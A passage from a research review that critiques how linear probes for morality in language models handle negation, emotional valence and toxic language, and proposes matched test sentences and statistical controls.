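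Other statements still scored negative where agreement was expected. These tended to contain strongly negative words, and several condemned something, so Hämmerl and colleagues reworded them too. In the statement about hurting a defenceless animal, they changed "one of the worst things" a person could do to "one of the best things", again with the sign reversed.

The number of statements that needed rewording suggests that the score followed individual words. But the paper doesn't report scores for the original wordings, so we can't tell how many negated or condemning statements the method got wrong. One statement that kept its original wording was "It is better to do good than to do bad", which the questionnaire includes to catch people who aren't paying attention. It should score close to 1, but the models gave it scores from −0.55 to slightly above zero.

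Hämmerl and colleagues also apply two standards to condemnations. They count a negative score for "Traitors like you!" as correct, treating it as a rating of the treachery. They count a negative score for the statement about hurting animals as an error, because there they want the score to rate the speaker's view. A score that consistently rated the act described would be negative for both, so some of the questionnaire "errors" may be reasonable ratings of the acts. This explanation doesn't apply to the statement about doing good.

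### Harmful claims paired with safe ones

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) tested negation on a larger scale in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They used 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2. They tested the models on pairs of claims about social groups, one harmful and one safe.

Their method builds on Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS, which trains a linear probe without labels. Each claim x appears twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻). Training minimises

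(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

where p is the probe's output, between 0 and 1. The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second term is zero only when one of the outputs is zero, which discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

The polarity-aware version, PA-CCS, compares the probe's outputs for the two claims in a pair. Let S⁺ and S⁻ be the outputs for the safe claim with "Yes" and "No", and H⁺ and H⁻ those for the harmful claim. Two measures summarise them:

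Polar Consistency = ½[(S⁺ − H⁻)² + (S⁻ − H⁺)²] × sign(S⁺ − H⁺) × sign(H⁻ − S⁻)

Contradiction Index = S⁺H⁺ + S⁻H⁻

Polar Consistency is close to zero when accepting the safe claim gets the same output as rejecting the harmful one. It is negative when the probe scores one claim higher if the answer is "Yes" and the other higher if the answer is "No". The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both claims or rejects both. The first row below is an example from the paper, and the other two follow from the formulas.

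| Probe | S⁺ | S⁻ | H⁺ | H⁻ | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the claims | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Gives 0.5 to everything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Almost ignores the difference | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Polar Consistency alone cannot distinguish an excellent probe from a useless one, and Sadiekh and colleagues advise reading it alongside the Contradiction Index and accuracy. At accuracies of 75% or more, the median Contradiction Index was 0.41, not far below the 0.50 of a probe that has learned nothing.

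The probe's accuracy was modest. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, it exceeded 62.5% in about half of the layers and reached 75% in 28% of them. In the smaller models, it reached 75% in only 1.6% of layers.

### Replacing "not" with a meaningless word

One of the datasets has 625 pairs built by negation. Sometimes the harmful claim contains "not" and sometimes the safe one does, as in the wallet grid. "Not" occurs in 52.8% of the harmful claims and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a classifier that flagged every claim containing "not" as harmful would get only about 52.6% right.

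However, only one of the seven pairs that Sadiekh and colleagues print in a longer version of the paper differs in negation alone. Another contrasts "Women are not suited for leadership roles" with "Women excel in leadership roles", which a probe could tell apart by the word "excel".

As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced every "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed Polar Consistency by 0.274 and the Contradiction Index by 0.322 on average. The differences between the negation dataset and a mixed one, which also includes freely rephrased pairs, were only 0.030 and 0.073. They conclude that their measures respond to meaningful polarity rather than surface patterns.

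The control shows that words like "excel" can't fully explain the result, because they stay in the sentence after the replacement. It doesn't show that the probe handles negation correctly, because replacing "not" with "ttt" both removes the negation and adds a meaningless string. "Women are ttt suited for leadership roles" is still labeled "harmful", although a reader who ignores "ttt" would see a harmless claim.

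Tests with other replacements, including "moo", "432" and a row of slashes, suggest that the replacement text has effects of its own. Every replacement lowered accuracy wherever a model had separated the claims with at least 62.5% accuracy. But the two polarity measures showed no common trend in the small models, and the slashes disrupted them most in Gemma.

In a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on hate speech, both measures stayed almost the same whatever replaced "not". Removing "not" should change the meaning of about half the sentences, so this result suggests that the probe relied on other words, although the paper describes it as stability.

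An ordinary adverb would be a better replacement. "Women are also suited for leadership roles" is grammatical and clearly safe, so a probe should switch its classification if it handles negation but not if it relies on the surrounding words.

The study leaves two gaps for research on moral probes. Sadiekh and colleagues seem to have trained a separate probe on each dataset, so they did not test whether a probe trained on affirmative sentences still works on negated ones. They also studied accepting or rejecting a stereotype, which differs from recognising that someone has done wrong.

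### Evidence from truth, sentiment and harm probes

Truth probes have been tested for transfer from affirmative to negated sentences, but moral probes have not. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative facts were almost perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the facts, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10. They ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones, as a probe would if it ignored "not" and gave "Paris is not in France" the score for "Paris is in France". The problem went away in the middle layers.

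A moral probe with this flaw would classify the left column of the wallet grid correctly and reverse every label in the right column. Ordinary test accuracy would not reveal the flaw. Moral probes can score highly even at the first layer, as Reblitz-Richardson's did, so a researcher who picks a layer by accuracy could easily choose one where negation has not yet taken effect.

A word's sentiment can change across layers in the same way. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) tracked words such as "fail" and "doubt" through GPT-2 small. In negated contexts, their position on the sentiment direction was negative in the first couple of layers and positive a few layers later, so even in this small, old model, the words' activations came to reflect the "not" before them.

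How well truth probes generalize to negated statements may depend on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tests this on models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B, using probes trained on affirmative statements and tested on negated ones. It uses a lenient criterion, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success.

Work on newer sentiment probes often does not test negation. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight emotion scores from two Qwen2.5 models and classified 89% and 91% of tweets correctly as positive or negative. They also used film-review sentences but describe no separate test on negated text. If negation changed the sentiment of only a small share of the tweets, a probe could misclassify all of those and still score about 90%.

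The best evidence on texts that mention a wrong without committing it comes from probes for harmful requests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that such probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful. The probes clearly outperformed word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of that lead disappeared on an independent set.

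*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes standard probes raising false alarms when users asked for help with Plague Inc., a game about spreading a disease, because of the vocabulary in their requests. A probe that used more of the surrounding text classified the same conversations correctly.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) uses 450 matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests. It describes cases in which probes ranked broad collections of requests well but the matched pairs much worse. Moving the decision threshold did not fix the errors, so they came from the probes' scores.

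These results may not apply to moral probes. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared a direction for harmful requests with the part of activation space that represents the moral foundations. In GPT-OSS and in distilled reasoning models, about 85% of the harm direction lay outside that part, though the overlap was larger in OLMo-3. If alarming words cause errors in a harm probe, it is reasonable to suspect that they also cause errors in a moral probe, but the moral probe has to be tested separately.

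### A negation test for moral probes

Reblitz-Richardson's compositional pairs have no category for negation, and the nearest published example contrasts "welcome" with "unwelcome". ETHICS has many negated sentences, including excuses that begin "No, I don't...". Researchers who have already trained probes on ETHICS could start by reporting accuracy separately for items with and without a negation.

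A proper test would take a probe trained on affirmative sentences and apply it, without retraining, to a grid like the one about the wallet, with many different acts. In idealised form, the possible results are easy to tell apart:

| Probe | Affirmative sentences | Negated sentences | All four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the verb and ignores negation | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Reads the verb but treats any "not" as a sign of innocence | 100% | 50% | 75% |
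| Combines the verb with the negation | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The grid should also include negation without the word "not", as in "I refused to steal her wallet" and "I failed to return her wallet". Both "refused" and "failed" sound negative, but only the second sentence describes a wrong.

Condemned and reported wrongs need a graded comparison, because their correct label depends on what the probe is for. One option is to place each sentence between the committed and the negated version of the same act:

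position = (score of the sentence − score of the negated version) / (score of the committed version − score of the negated version)

If higher scores mean "more wrong", a position of 1 means that the probe scores the sentence like a confession, and 0 means that it scores it like a denial. A probe for wrong acts should put "The police said that a waiter had stolen her wallet" near 1, and a monitor for bad intentions should put it near 0. Neither should put "Stealing her wallet would be despicable" above 1, though a probe that adds up bad words might well do so. The measure makes sense only if the probe scores the confession clearly higher than the denial, so the plain negation test has to come first.

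## Emotional tone and tests that separate wrong from unpleasant

A probe that handles negation correctly could still be measuring pleasantness rather than wrongness. To separate the two, researchers need scenes that are unpleasant but not wrong, such as finding a dead rat, and scenes that are wrong but not unpleasant. Cho and colleagues wrote sentences like these, but used them to study the ratings that models give in their answers. Nobody appears to have published the same test on a moral probe.

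### How closely wrongness and unpleasantness go together

Some researchers have treated a correlation with pleasantness as evidence that a moral measure works. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, tracked the moral associations of English words over two centuries of books. They took lists of virtuous and vicious words from a psychologists' dictionary, averaged the word vectors in each list, and scored other words by which average was closer. To validate the scores, they compared them with human ratings of how pleasant words are, and found correlations of 0.43 for word vectors from Google Books and 0.38 for vectors from a smaller collection of American texts.

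They did not expect a perfect match, because a word like "dessert" is pleasant without being moral. But a method that measured only pleasantness would have passed this check even more easily. They also chose the words with the most neutral pleasantness ratings as their morally irrelevant set, so their classifier for moral relevance, which was 84% accurate, may have worked by detecting emotional charge.

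A correlation of 0.43 means that pleasantness and the moral score share only about 18% of their variance. In the main stimuli of Cho and colleagues, where Claude rated both properties, morality and valence correlate at 1.00. Much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers chose their items. A dictionary contains many words like "dessert", which are pleasant but morally neutral. The 17 acts behind Cho and colleagues' sentences include seven good deeds, such as donating a kidney, seven bad ones, such as attacking a crowded venue, and only three trivial ones, such as taking the elevator.

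### Hot baths and dead rats

Cho and colleagues tested whether models confuse different kinds of goodness, a problem they call value entanglement. They wrote each of the 17 acts with four degrees of grammatical error, giving 68 sentences. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated (r = 0.05), but many models gave lower grammar ratings to sentences about bad acts. On a scale from −10 to 10, people rated the grammar of an error-free sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop 8.2, while Qwen2.5 7B rated it −3.8.

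A second set of 68 sentences described the same acts with objects at four price levels in the background. In the kidney donation, for example, the narrator notices the nurse's watch, which ranges from a $25 Casio to a Patek Philippe. Many models rated the objects as less valuable when the act was bad.

These models might be marking down anything unpleasant. To check, Cho and colleagues wrote 17 morally neutral scenes, ranging from sinking into a hot bath to finding a dead rat behind a cupboard. They combined these with the same four levels of grammatical error, and separately with the same background objects. If valence causes the confusion, models should also mark down the grammar of the dead rat sentence and the price of a watch in an unpleasant scene.

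The table shows how strongly some of the models' grammar and price ratings correlated with their own valence ratings in the neutral scenes and morality ratings in the moral ones. A dash means the model showed no significant moral effect to explain.

| Model | Grammar and valence | Grammar and morality | Price and valence | Price and morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
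| Qwen3 8B | – | – | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | – | – | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

On the grammar task, correlations across 11 models averaged 0.18 with valence and 0.37 with morality. Across all 30 combinations of model and task, they averaged 0.28 and 0.48. The individual valence correlations in the paper average slightly less, 0.16 for grammar and 0.26 overall. Valence had the higher correlation in only three of the 30 cases, all about prices (Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-5.4 Nano). Cho and colleagues conclude that valence may contribute to the price effect in some models but does not explain entanglement in general.

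This comparison is fair only if the neutral scenes vary in pleasantness as much as the moral acts do. If their spread is only a fraction k of the moral acts' spread, a correlation r that comes entirely from valence shrinks to

k·r / √(k²r² + 1 − r²)

With r = 0.37 and k = 0.5, this is about 0.20, close to the 0.18 that Cho and colleagues found for grammar. The true k may well be higher than 0.5, because the sample scenes have valence ratings from 1.3 to 8.6. Still, an attack on a crowd is surely worse than a dead rat, so the milder scenes may explain some of the gap between 0.18 and 0.37.

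A narrower spread cannot explain OLMo's price ratings. Halving the spread would lower a correlation of 0.89 only to about 0.70, and OLMo's correlation with valence was 0.06. But the moral effect on OLMo's price ratings disappeared when the prompt defined economic value more carefully, gave worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning, so OLMo may have misunderstood the original question.

### Balancing the valence of good and bad acts

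The neutral scenes contain no wrongdoing, so they can't show how much valence matters when morality varies too. To examine this, Cho and colleagues used their rewritten moral sentences, in which the circumstances offset the emotional tone of the act. In one sentence, a hospital worker's shift runs four hours over, the last train has gone, and the worker takes the blame for a dosing error to protect the night nurse. In its counterpart, the worker leaves on time and says nothing while the manager blames the nurse. Claude rated these acts 7.4 and 2.6 for morality, and rated both sentences 4.9 for valence.

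Morality and valence still correlated at 0.57 in the grammar set and 0.67 in the price set. Cho and colleagues removed this remaining link statistically with a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly two ratings would still be related among sentences of equal valence. With M for morality, G for grammar and V for valence, the standard formula is

r(MG, given V) = (r(MG) − r(MV) × r(GV)) / √((1 − r(MV)²) × (1 − r(GV)²))

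The numerator subtracts the correlation that valence alone would produce, and the denominator rescales the result to the variation that valence leaves unexplained. In Qwen2.5 7B, this adjustment changed the correlation slightly, from 0.38 to 0.30 for grammar and from 0.45 to 0.46 for price.

The formula for partial correlation allows the rise to 0.46, though it looks odd. If Qwen's moral ratings are as closely tied to valence as Claude's, the published results imply a correlation of about 0.25 between grammar and valence and about 0.17 between price and valence. For prices, the numerator is then 0.45 − 0.67 × 0.17, or about 0.34, and the denominator is about 0.73. Controlling for valence removes much of the variation in the moral ratings but little of their overlap with price, so the correlation rises slightly.

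Errors in the valence ratings would make this control too weak. Suppose that valence alone links morality and grammar, correlating 0.8 with morality and 0.6 with grammar. Morality and grammar would then correlate at 0.48, and controlling for perfect valence ratings would reduce this to zero. If the ratings correlated only 0.7 with true valence, a partial correlation of about 0.33 would remain.

Random error in Claude's valence ratings could explain the whole of the real grammar result only if those ratings correlated at about 0.6 or less with whatever Qwen responds to. That would be low for Claude, whose moral ratings correlate at 0.98 with people's, although nobody has checked its valence ratings against human ones. No amount of random error could explain the whole price result, because true valence would have to correlate with morality at more than 1, which is impossible.

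A systematic difference between Claude's and Qwen's valence ratings could still matter. In the neutral scenes, Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings correlated at 0.85 with its own valence ratings, so an implied correlation of 0.17 in the rewritten set is surprisingly low. Claude presumably weighed the shift against the deed when it rated both hospital sentences 4.9, whereas Qwen may respond mainly to the deed, which comes last. If so, the valence that Qwen responds to would still follow morality, because taking the blame for a colleague is more pleasant to read about than letting her take it, and Claude's overall ratings could not remove this confound. Repeating the analysis with Qwen's own valence ratings, and with the clauses in the opposite order, would test this explanation.

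### Why ratings cannot clear the moral direction

All these controls concern the ratings that models give when asked, so they do not show that the moral direction in the activations is free of valence. The 48 heroic and 48 terrible deeds that define that direction are also some of the most and least pleasant sentences in the study. Cho and colleagues found a significant correlation between the direction and human moral ratings of 464 other scenarios. But those scenarios include one about pushing an amputee in front of a train, and a valence direction would probably also do well on items like that.

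Ratings and activations can also differ considerably in the same model. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of morality and grammar correlated at 0.48, but the projections of the same sentences onto its moral and grammatical directions reached a correlation of 0.75 at layer 21. For price and morality, the sign changed, with the ratings correlating at 0.73 and the projections at −0.80 at layer 17. We therefore learn little about what the directions contain by controlling for valence in the ratings.

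Intervening on the activations also left open whether morality or valence affects the price ratings. When Cho and colleagues reversed the part of Qwen's activations that lay along the moral direction, the correlation between its price ratings and true prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. They take this as evidence that moral information interferes with judgements of price. But Qwen is one of the three models whose price ratings followed valence more closely than morality, so if the moral direction contains valence, reversing it could produce the same improvement.

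A direct test would need no new sentences. One would project the error-free neutral scenes onto the moral direction and compare the spread with that of the moral acts:

valence share = (pleasant scenes − unpleasant scenes) / (good acts − bad acts)

Each term is the average projection of the sentences in that group onto the direction. The hot bath and the dead rat would score about the same on a direction that doesn't encode valence, so the share would be near 0. A share of 0.5 would mean that moving from unpleasant to pleasant scenes, all morally neutral, shifts the score half as far as moving from bad acts to good ones.

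### What six moral directions have in common

In a model's activations, the directions found by Reblitz-Richardson's six moral-foundation probes have an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a control set of six non-moral concepts. A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

The non-moral control concepts were sentiment, register (how formal the text is), grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Only sentiment is emotional, so none of the 15 pairs in the average cosine contains two emotional concepts, whereas every pair in the moral set does. The control average therefore can't show whether emotional concepts share a common axis.

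A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each moral direction has a component of length a along one emotional axis, and the rest of each direction is perpendicular to that axis and to the other directions. Any two moral directions then have a cosine of a², so a value of 0.26 needs a length of only about 0.51. If emotional concepts in the control set had the same component, the average would depend on how many of them there were:

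| Emotional concepts among the six | Pairs with two emotional concepts | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 of 15 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 3 of 15 | 0.052 |
| 6 | 15 of 15 | 0.26 |

With one emotional concept in the control set, the model predicts an average near zero even if the moral directions share only emotion. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and claims only that the common component is moral relative to this particular control set. The paper identifies the missing control as a set of emotional but non-moral concepts with matched neutral sentences.

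The choice of neutral sentences affects the cosine too. Reblitz-Richardson also contrasted six sets of non-moral sentences with a single shared set of 40 neutral statements, and the average cosine rose to 0.53. If direction i is roughly pᵢ − n, where pᵢ is the average activation for one concept and n is the average for the neutral statements, then every direction contains the same −n. If these vectors are independent and equal in length, this shared term alone gives a cosine of 0.5.

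The six moral probes avoid this problem because each has its own neutral sentences. However, "She greeted the woman" matches "She betrayed the woman" in length, grammar and topic but not in emotional charge, so subtracting one from the other keeps the emotional difference.

The same problem weakens a replication on other material. Reblitz-Richardson computed new directions in the larger OLMo-2 7B from 30 published vignettes about moral violations, five for each foundation. The average cosine was 0.62 at one layer. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the high value to the small sample and relies only on the cosine being positive. But these directions all used a shared neutral baseline, which by itself made the cosine positive for six non-moral concepts.

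### Comparing wrongs with other wrongs

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared moral violations with other violations instead of neutral text. In each of 14 models, they built a direction for each of five moral foundations from the difference between average activations on violations of that foundation and on comparison sentences. The comparison sentences described either violations of the other foundations or breaches of social convention in the same format. Wearing pyjamas to the office would be one such breach.

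These choices remove much of the valence difference, since both sides of the comparison describe bad behaviour, but some probably remains. Cruelty to an animal is more upsetting than cheating at cards, so a direction for care violations may still partly reflect emotional intensity. Breaches of convention are generally milder than moral wrongs, so those comparisons also differ in unpleasantness.

Comparing foundations with one another also removes whatever wrongness they have in common. If each of the five foundations is compared with the other four, using equal numbers of examples from each, the five difference vectors add up to zero. If the vectors are also the same length, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −0.25. These directions can help distinguish betrayal from cruelty, but they can't show whether wrong acts share a moral axis or an emotional one.

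### A control set of good and bad news

The control that Reblitz-Richardson calls for needs emotional sentences without wrongdoing, and *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) provides a useful template. Each item has a good, a bad and a neutral version on the same topic. In one item, which involves no wrongdoing, the narrator has just got into a dream PhD programme, been rejected from it, or received an email about it.

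Researchers could write six sets of such items, for example about exam results, illness, weather, sport, lost property and household repairs. Each set would have 32 matched pairs, as in the moral experiment. They would train a probe on each set, then compare the average cosine between moral directions, between emotional directions, and between a moral and an emotional direction.

The third average, between the two groups, tests whether a single emotional axis explains both. If it does, and the emotional directions have an average cosine of E, the between-group average should be about √(0.26 × E), or about 0.31 when E = 0.36. A value near zero would mean that the moral directions share something other than this emotional axis, and a value in between would point to a mixture.

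The bad-news versions match the moral probes better, because those probes separate sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from neutral ones. Good and bad news may also need separate tests at each layer. Venkatesh copied activations from emotional prompts into neutral ones, one layer at a time, in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Bad news had its largest effect on the output 14% to 27% of the way through the network, and good news at 53% to 66%. If moral probes depend on valence, they may depend on it more at some layers than others.

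### When remorse makes an act more acceptable

Models' moral verdicts do not always follow emotional valence. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotion words to 4,678 contested everyday situations without changing the act. In one, the narrator buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting from a shelter, either "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated each version's acceptability from 1 to 7.

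Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative emotions lowered them, by as much as 1.21 and 1.15 points in Qwen-3-8B. The shifts were much smaller in GPT-5.1, at +0.12 and −0.24. Some emotions had the opposite effect. Remorse made acts more acceptable although it is unpleasant, and relief made them less acceptable although it is pleasant. Saim and Jiang suggest that remorse shows the narrator admits a fault, while relief implies the narrator expected to be caught.

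Four human annotators rated 100 of the situations. Their average rating was 3.82 for the original versions, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one, so on average they did not penalise negative feelings. Only one of the four showed the models' usual pattern. Four people are too few to show how readers in general respond, but the result does not support the idea that an unpleasant emotion makes an act seem worse.

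Remorse and relief would make a good test for a moral probe. Adding "feeling remorse" makes a sentence less pleasant, but these models rate it as more acceptable. A probe that tracks valence should give the sentence a higher wrongness score, while one that tracks the model's acceptability rating should give it a lower score. Relief should produce the opposite pattern.

Joy and sadness are less useful here because if a model's verdict shifts with the narrator's mood, as Qwen-3-8B's often did, an accurate probe of that verdict will shift too. Saim and Jiang measured only ratings, so this test would also require recording activations.

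### A worked set of four sentences

Sentences with nearly identical wording can still differ in both wrongness and pleasantness. Saim and Jiang reprint a group of four ETHICS items that differ by only a few words. In each, a narrator expects a boyfriend to pay for dinner and gives a different reason. Two reasons are reasonable (an anniversary and a birthday) and two are unreasonable (his brother has died, and the narrator cheated on him). The reasonable ones are also pleasant and the unreasonable ones unpleasant, so a probe that detects only pleasantness could classify all four correctly.

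A better set varies the two properties separately:

| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "One glorious morning, Mara sold her flatmate's bike, not her own." | "One miserable morning, Mara sold her flatmate's bike, not her own." |
| Permissible | "One glorious morning, Mara sold her own bike, not her flatmate's." | "One miserable morning, Mara sold her own bike, not her flatmate's." |

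As in the lifeguard pair, the two sentences in each column contain the same words in a different order, so a baseline built on single words cannot tell them apart. The sentences in each row differ only in the word describing the morning.

Suppose a probe gives the four sentences these scores, with higher numbers meaning "more wrong":

| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.0 | 2.6 |
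| Permissible | −1.0 | 0.6 |

The effect of wrongness is the average difference between the rows, and the effect of unpleasantness is the average difference between the columns:

wrongness effect = ((1.0 − (−1.0)) + (2.6 − 0.6)) / 2 = 2.0

unpleasantness effect = ((2.6 − 1.0) + (0.6 − (−1.0))) / 2 = 1.6

This probe responds to both wrongness and pleasantness. It ranks the wrong sentence above the permissible one in each column, so its accuracy on pairs is 100%. With a cut-off at zero, it flags the innocent sale on a miserable morning as wrong, so its accuracy on single sentences is 75%. A probe that responds only to pleasantness would have a wrongness effect of zero and an accuracy of 50% on either measure.

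The two effects are not directly comparable, because selling someone else's bike may be a bigger change than bad weather. Human ratings would put them on a common footing. With enough sets of four, researchers could fit

probe score = a + b × rated wrongness + c × rated unpleasantness

and compare b with c, the change in score for each rated point.

### Why the cells are hard to match

The wrong bike sentence would probably be rated less pleasant than the permissible one in both columns, because the flatmate has lost a bike. A writer could compensate by making the permissible sale sadder, perhaps by saying that the bike was a present from Mara's late father. But the two sentences would then no longer contain the same words, so word choice would again be a possible explanation.

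Circumstances that change the tone can also change the moral verdict. Selling a flatmate's bike to pay for a funeral is more forgivable than selling it to pay for a holiday. Cho and colleagues' sentences about the market trader have the same problem. Returning an overpayment is harder for the trader after a terrible morning than after a good one, so the bad morning makes the tone less pleasant and the act more admirable. Weather is a safer way to vary the tone because it doesn't make a wrong act more excusable.

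Raters also need to know whose point of view to take when judging pleasantness. If they are asked how pleasant a sentence is to read, they may rate the theft lower because they disapprove of it. Their valence ratings would then partly reflect moral judgement, and controlling for valence would remove part of what the probe is supposed to detect. Asking how well things turn out for everyone in the scene, and using separate groups for the two ratings, should reduce this problem.

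The position of the tone phrase matters for probes that read only the last token, as Cho and colleagues' moral direction does. In the bike sentences, the weather always comes first and the ownership last, which may make the weather's effect look too small. Half of the sets should end with the weather instead.

Sentences balanced for emotional tone also tend to describe minor wrongs, because a pleasant scene can easily include someone keeping an overpayment, while a massacre is much harder to describe in a way that readers would rate as pleasant. A probe could therefore pass a test made up of petty thefts and still rely on horror when it scores an atrocity.

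## Toxic language and politely worded wrongs

Coarse language often accompanies bad behaviour, especially online, so a moral probe could score well by detecting swearing and insults. This confound differs from emotional tone, since a joking insult between friends can be both rude and cheerful.

No published study appears to have tested a moral probe on text in which toxicity and wrongness vary independently. The closest evidence is an older experiment that used a moral direction to make a language model write less toxic text.

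### What toxicity labels record

Google's moderation tool Perspective defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition is about manners and their effect on a conversation, so an act can be very wrong without meeting it. Perspective scores each text from 0 to 1, and researchers usually count scores of 0.5 or more as toxic.

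Some probes learn from scores like these instead of human judgements. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), a model responds to toxic comments, a separate classifier scores the responses, and the probe learns to predict those scores from the model's activations. A probe that predicted these scores perfectly would reproduce the classifier's mistakes. But human raters often disagree. In *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), three people rated each of 792 statements about minority groups as toxic, ambiguous or harmless, and all three agreed on only 55% of the statements.

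Hate speech is narrower than toxic language. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as abuse that targets a protected group, or people because they belong to one. Saying "You make me sick" to someone for a reason unrelated to such a group is toxic but isn't hate speech.

Toxicity overlaps with wrongness partly because abusing someone is usually wrong. Schramowski and colleagues go further and treat all toxic language as breaking social norms. That is true only if the norms include etiquette, since swearing at an object wrongs nobody. Abusive posts also contain many moral accusations. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that the most common way of framing a group in the statements they studied was to question its morality. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) uses a prompt that asks a model both whether a text is hateful and which moral foundation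 is most prominent in it.

The overlap between toxic language and wrongdoing should matter most for probes trained on online posts or user messages. Sentences written for moral probes, such as "She betrayed the woman", are usually civil, so a probe trained on them has little chance to learn to associate swearing with wrongdoing. It might still react to swearing if the model's activations for coarse text resemble those for wrongdoing.

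### A courteous fraud and a coarse kindness

In these four messages to a tenant, the sender of both messages in the top row has invented the eviction to get money:

| | Civil | Coarse |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Dear Mrs Hale, kindly send £800 today and we will gladly cancel your eviction." | "Send £800 today or you're out on your arse, you old cow." |
| Permissible | "Dear Mrs Hale, thank you, your rent has arrived." | "Put your bloody purse away, you daft sod, I've paid your rent." |

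A toxicity detector would flag both the fraud and the act of generosity in the right-hand column but miss the courteous fraud. A probe can't detect from the courteous letter alone that the eviction is invented, so a fair test item has to include that fact.

### Steering GPT-2 with a moral direction

Schramowski and colleagues used MoralDirection, which they had derived from BERT's embeddings of questions about everyday verbs, to filter the output of GPT-2. The filter works one token at a time:

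1. GPT-2 produces a shortlist of likely next tokens.
2. BERT embeds the whole text so far with each candidate added, and the projection onto the moral direction gives each version a score.
3. The filter removes candidates that score below a threshold t, but always keeps at least five.
4. GPT-2 picks the next token from those that remain.

RealToxicityPrompts tested GPT-2 by having it continue 100,000 text openings and write 10,000 texts without a prompt. Perspective scored the texts for toxicity. The table shows how often at least one of several generated texts was toxic.

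| Method | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, standard sampling | 31% | 87% | 47% |
| Blocking a list of banned words | 29% | 81% | 42% |
| DAPT (further training on non-toxic text) | 9% | 58% | 22% |
| PPLM (steering by a toxicity classifier) | 5% | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-2, longer shortlist | 43% | 71% | 29% |
| Moral filter, t = −0.5 | 22% | 44% | 13% |
| Moral filter, t = 0 | 7% | 31% | 7% |
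| Moral filter, t = 0.5 | 0% | 29% | 6% |

The moral filter needs a longer shortlist because it discards some of the candidates. This change alone lowered toxicity on prompted text, so the fair baseline for the filter is the fifth row. On toxic prompts, the filter with t = 0 reduced the rate from 71% to 31%, a cut of 56%. Measured against standard sampling, PPLM achieved a cut of 44%, DAPT 33% and the word list 7%. Without a prompt, the moral filter and PPLM both achieved 84%. The moral filter therefore does well, though its lead over PPLM is smaller than the raw percentages suggest. (The PPLM figures for prompted text also come from only 10,000 of the prompts.)

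### Does the direction detect broken norms or bad manners?

Schramowski and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the direction captures social norms, which toxic text breaks. They built it without toxicity labels, and the verbs at its negative end, such as "murder" and "destroy", are not swear words. The filter also can't be working like a simple list of banned words, because such a list had very little effect.

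The result could also mean that the direction is partly a toxicity detector. The verbs at its positive end include "congratulate", "compliment", "welcome" and "smile". These are friendly gestures, and their opposite is rudeness at least as much as wrongdoing. The direction gives "greeting my friend" a score of 0.8 but "helping old people" only 0.1, while people in both of the paper's surveys rated the two about equally highly. A gap this large is more plausible in a measure of friendliness than in a measure of morality.

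Pleasantness probably also plays a part. One prompt ends with "someone being an", which GPT-2 tended to complete with an insult. The filtered completions included "employee or contractor" at a threshold of t = 0, and "angel in my life" and "honest person" at t = 0.5. Raising the threshold only reduced toxicity on toxic prompts from 31% to 29%, but Schramowski and colleagues note that it made the text more positive.

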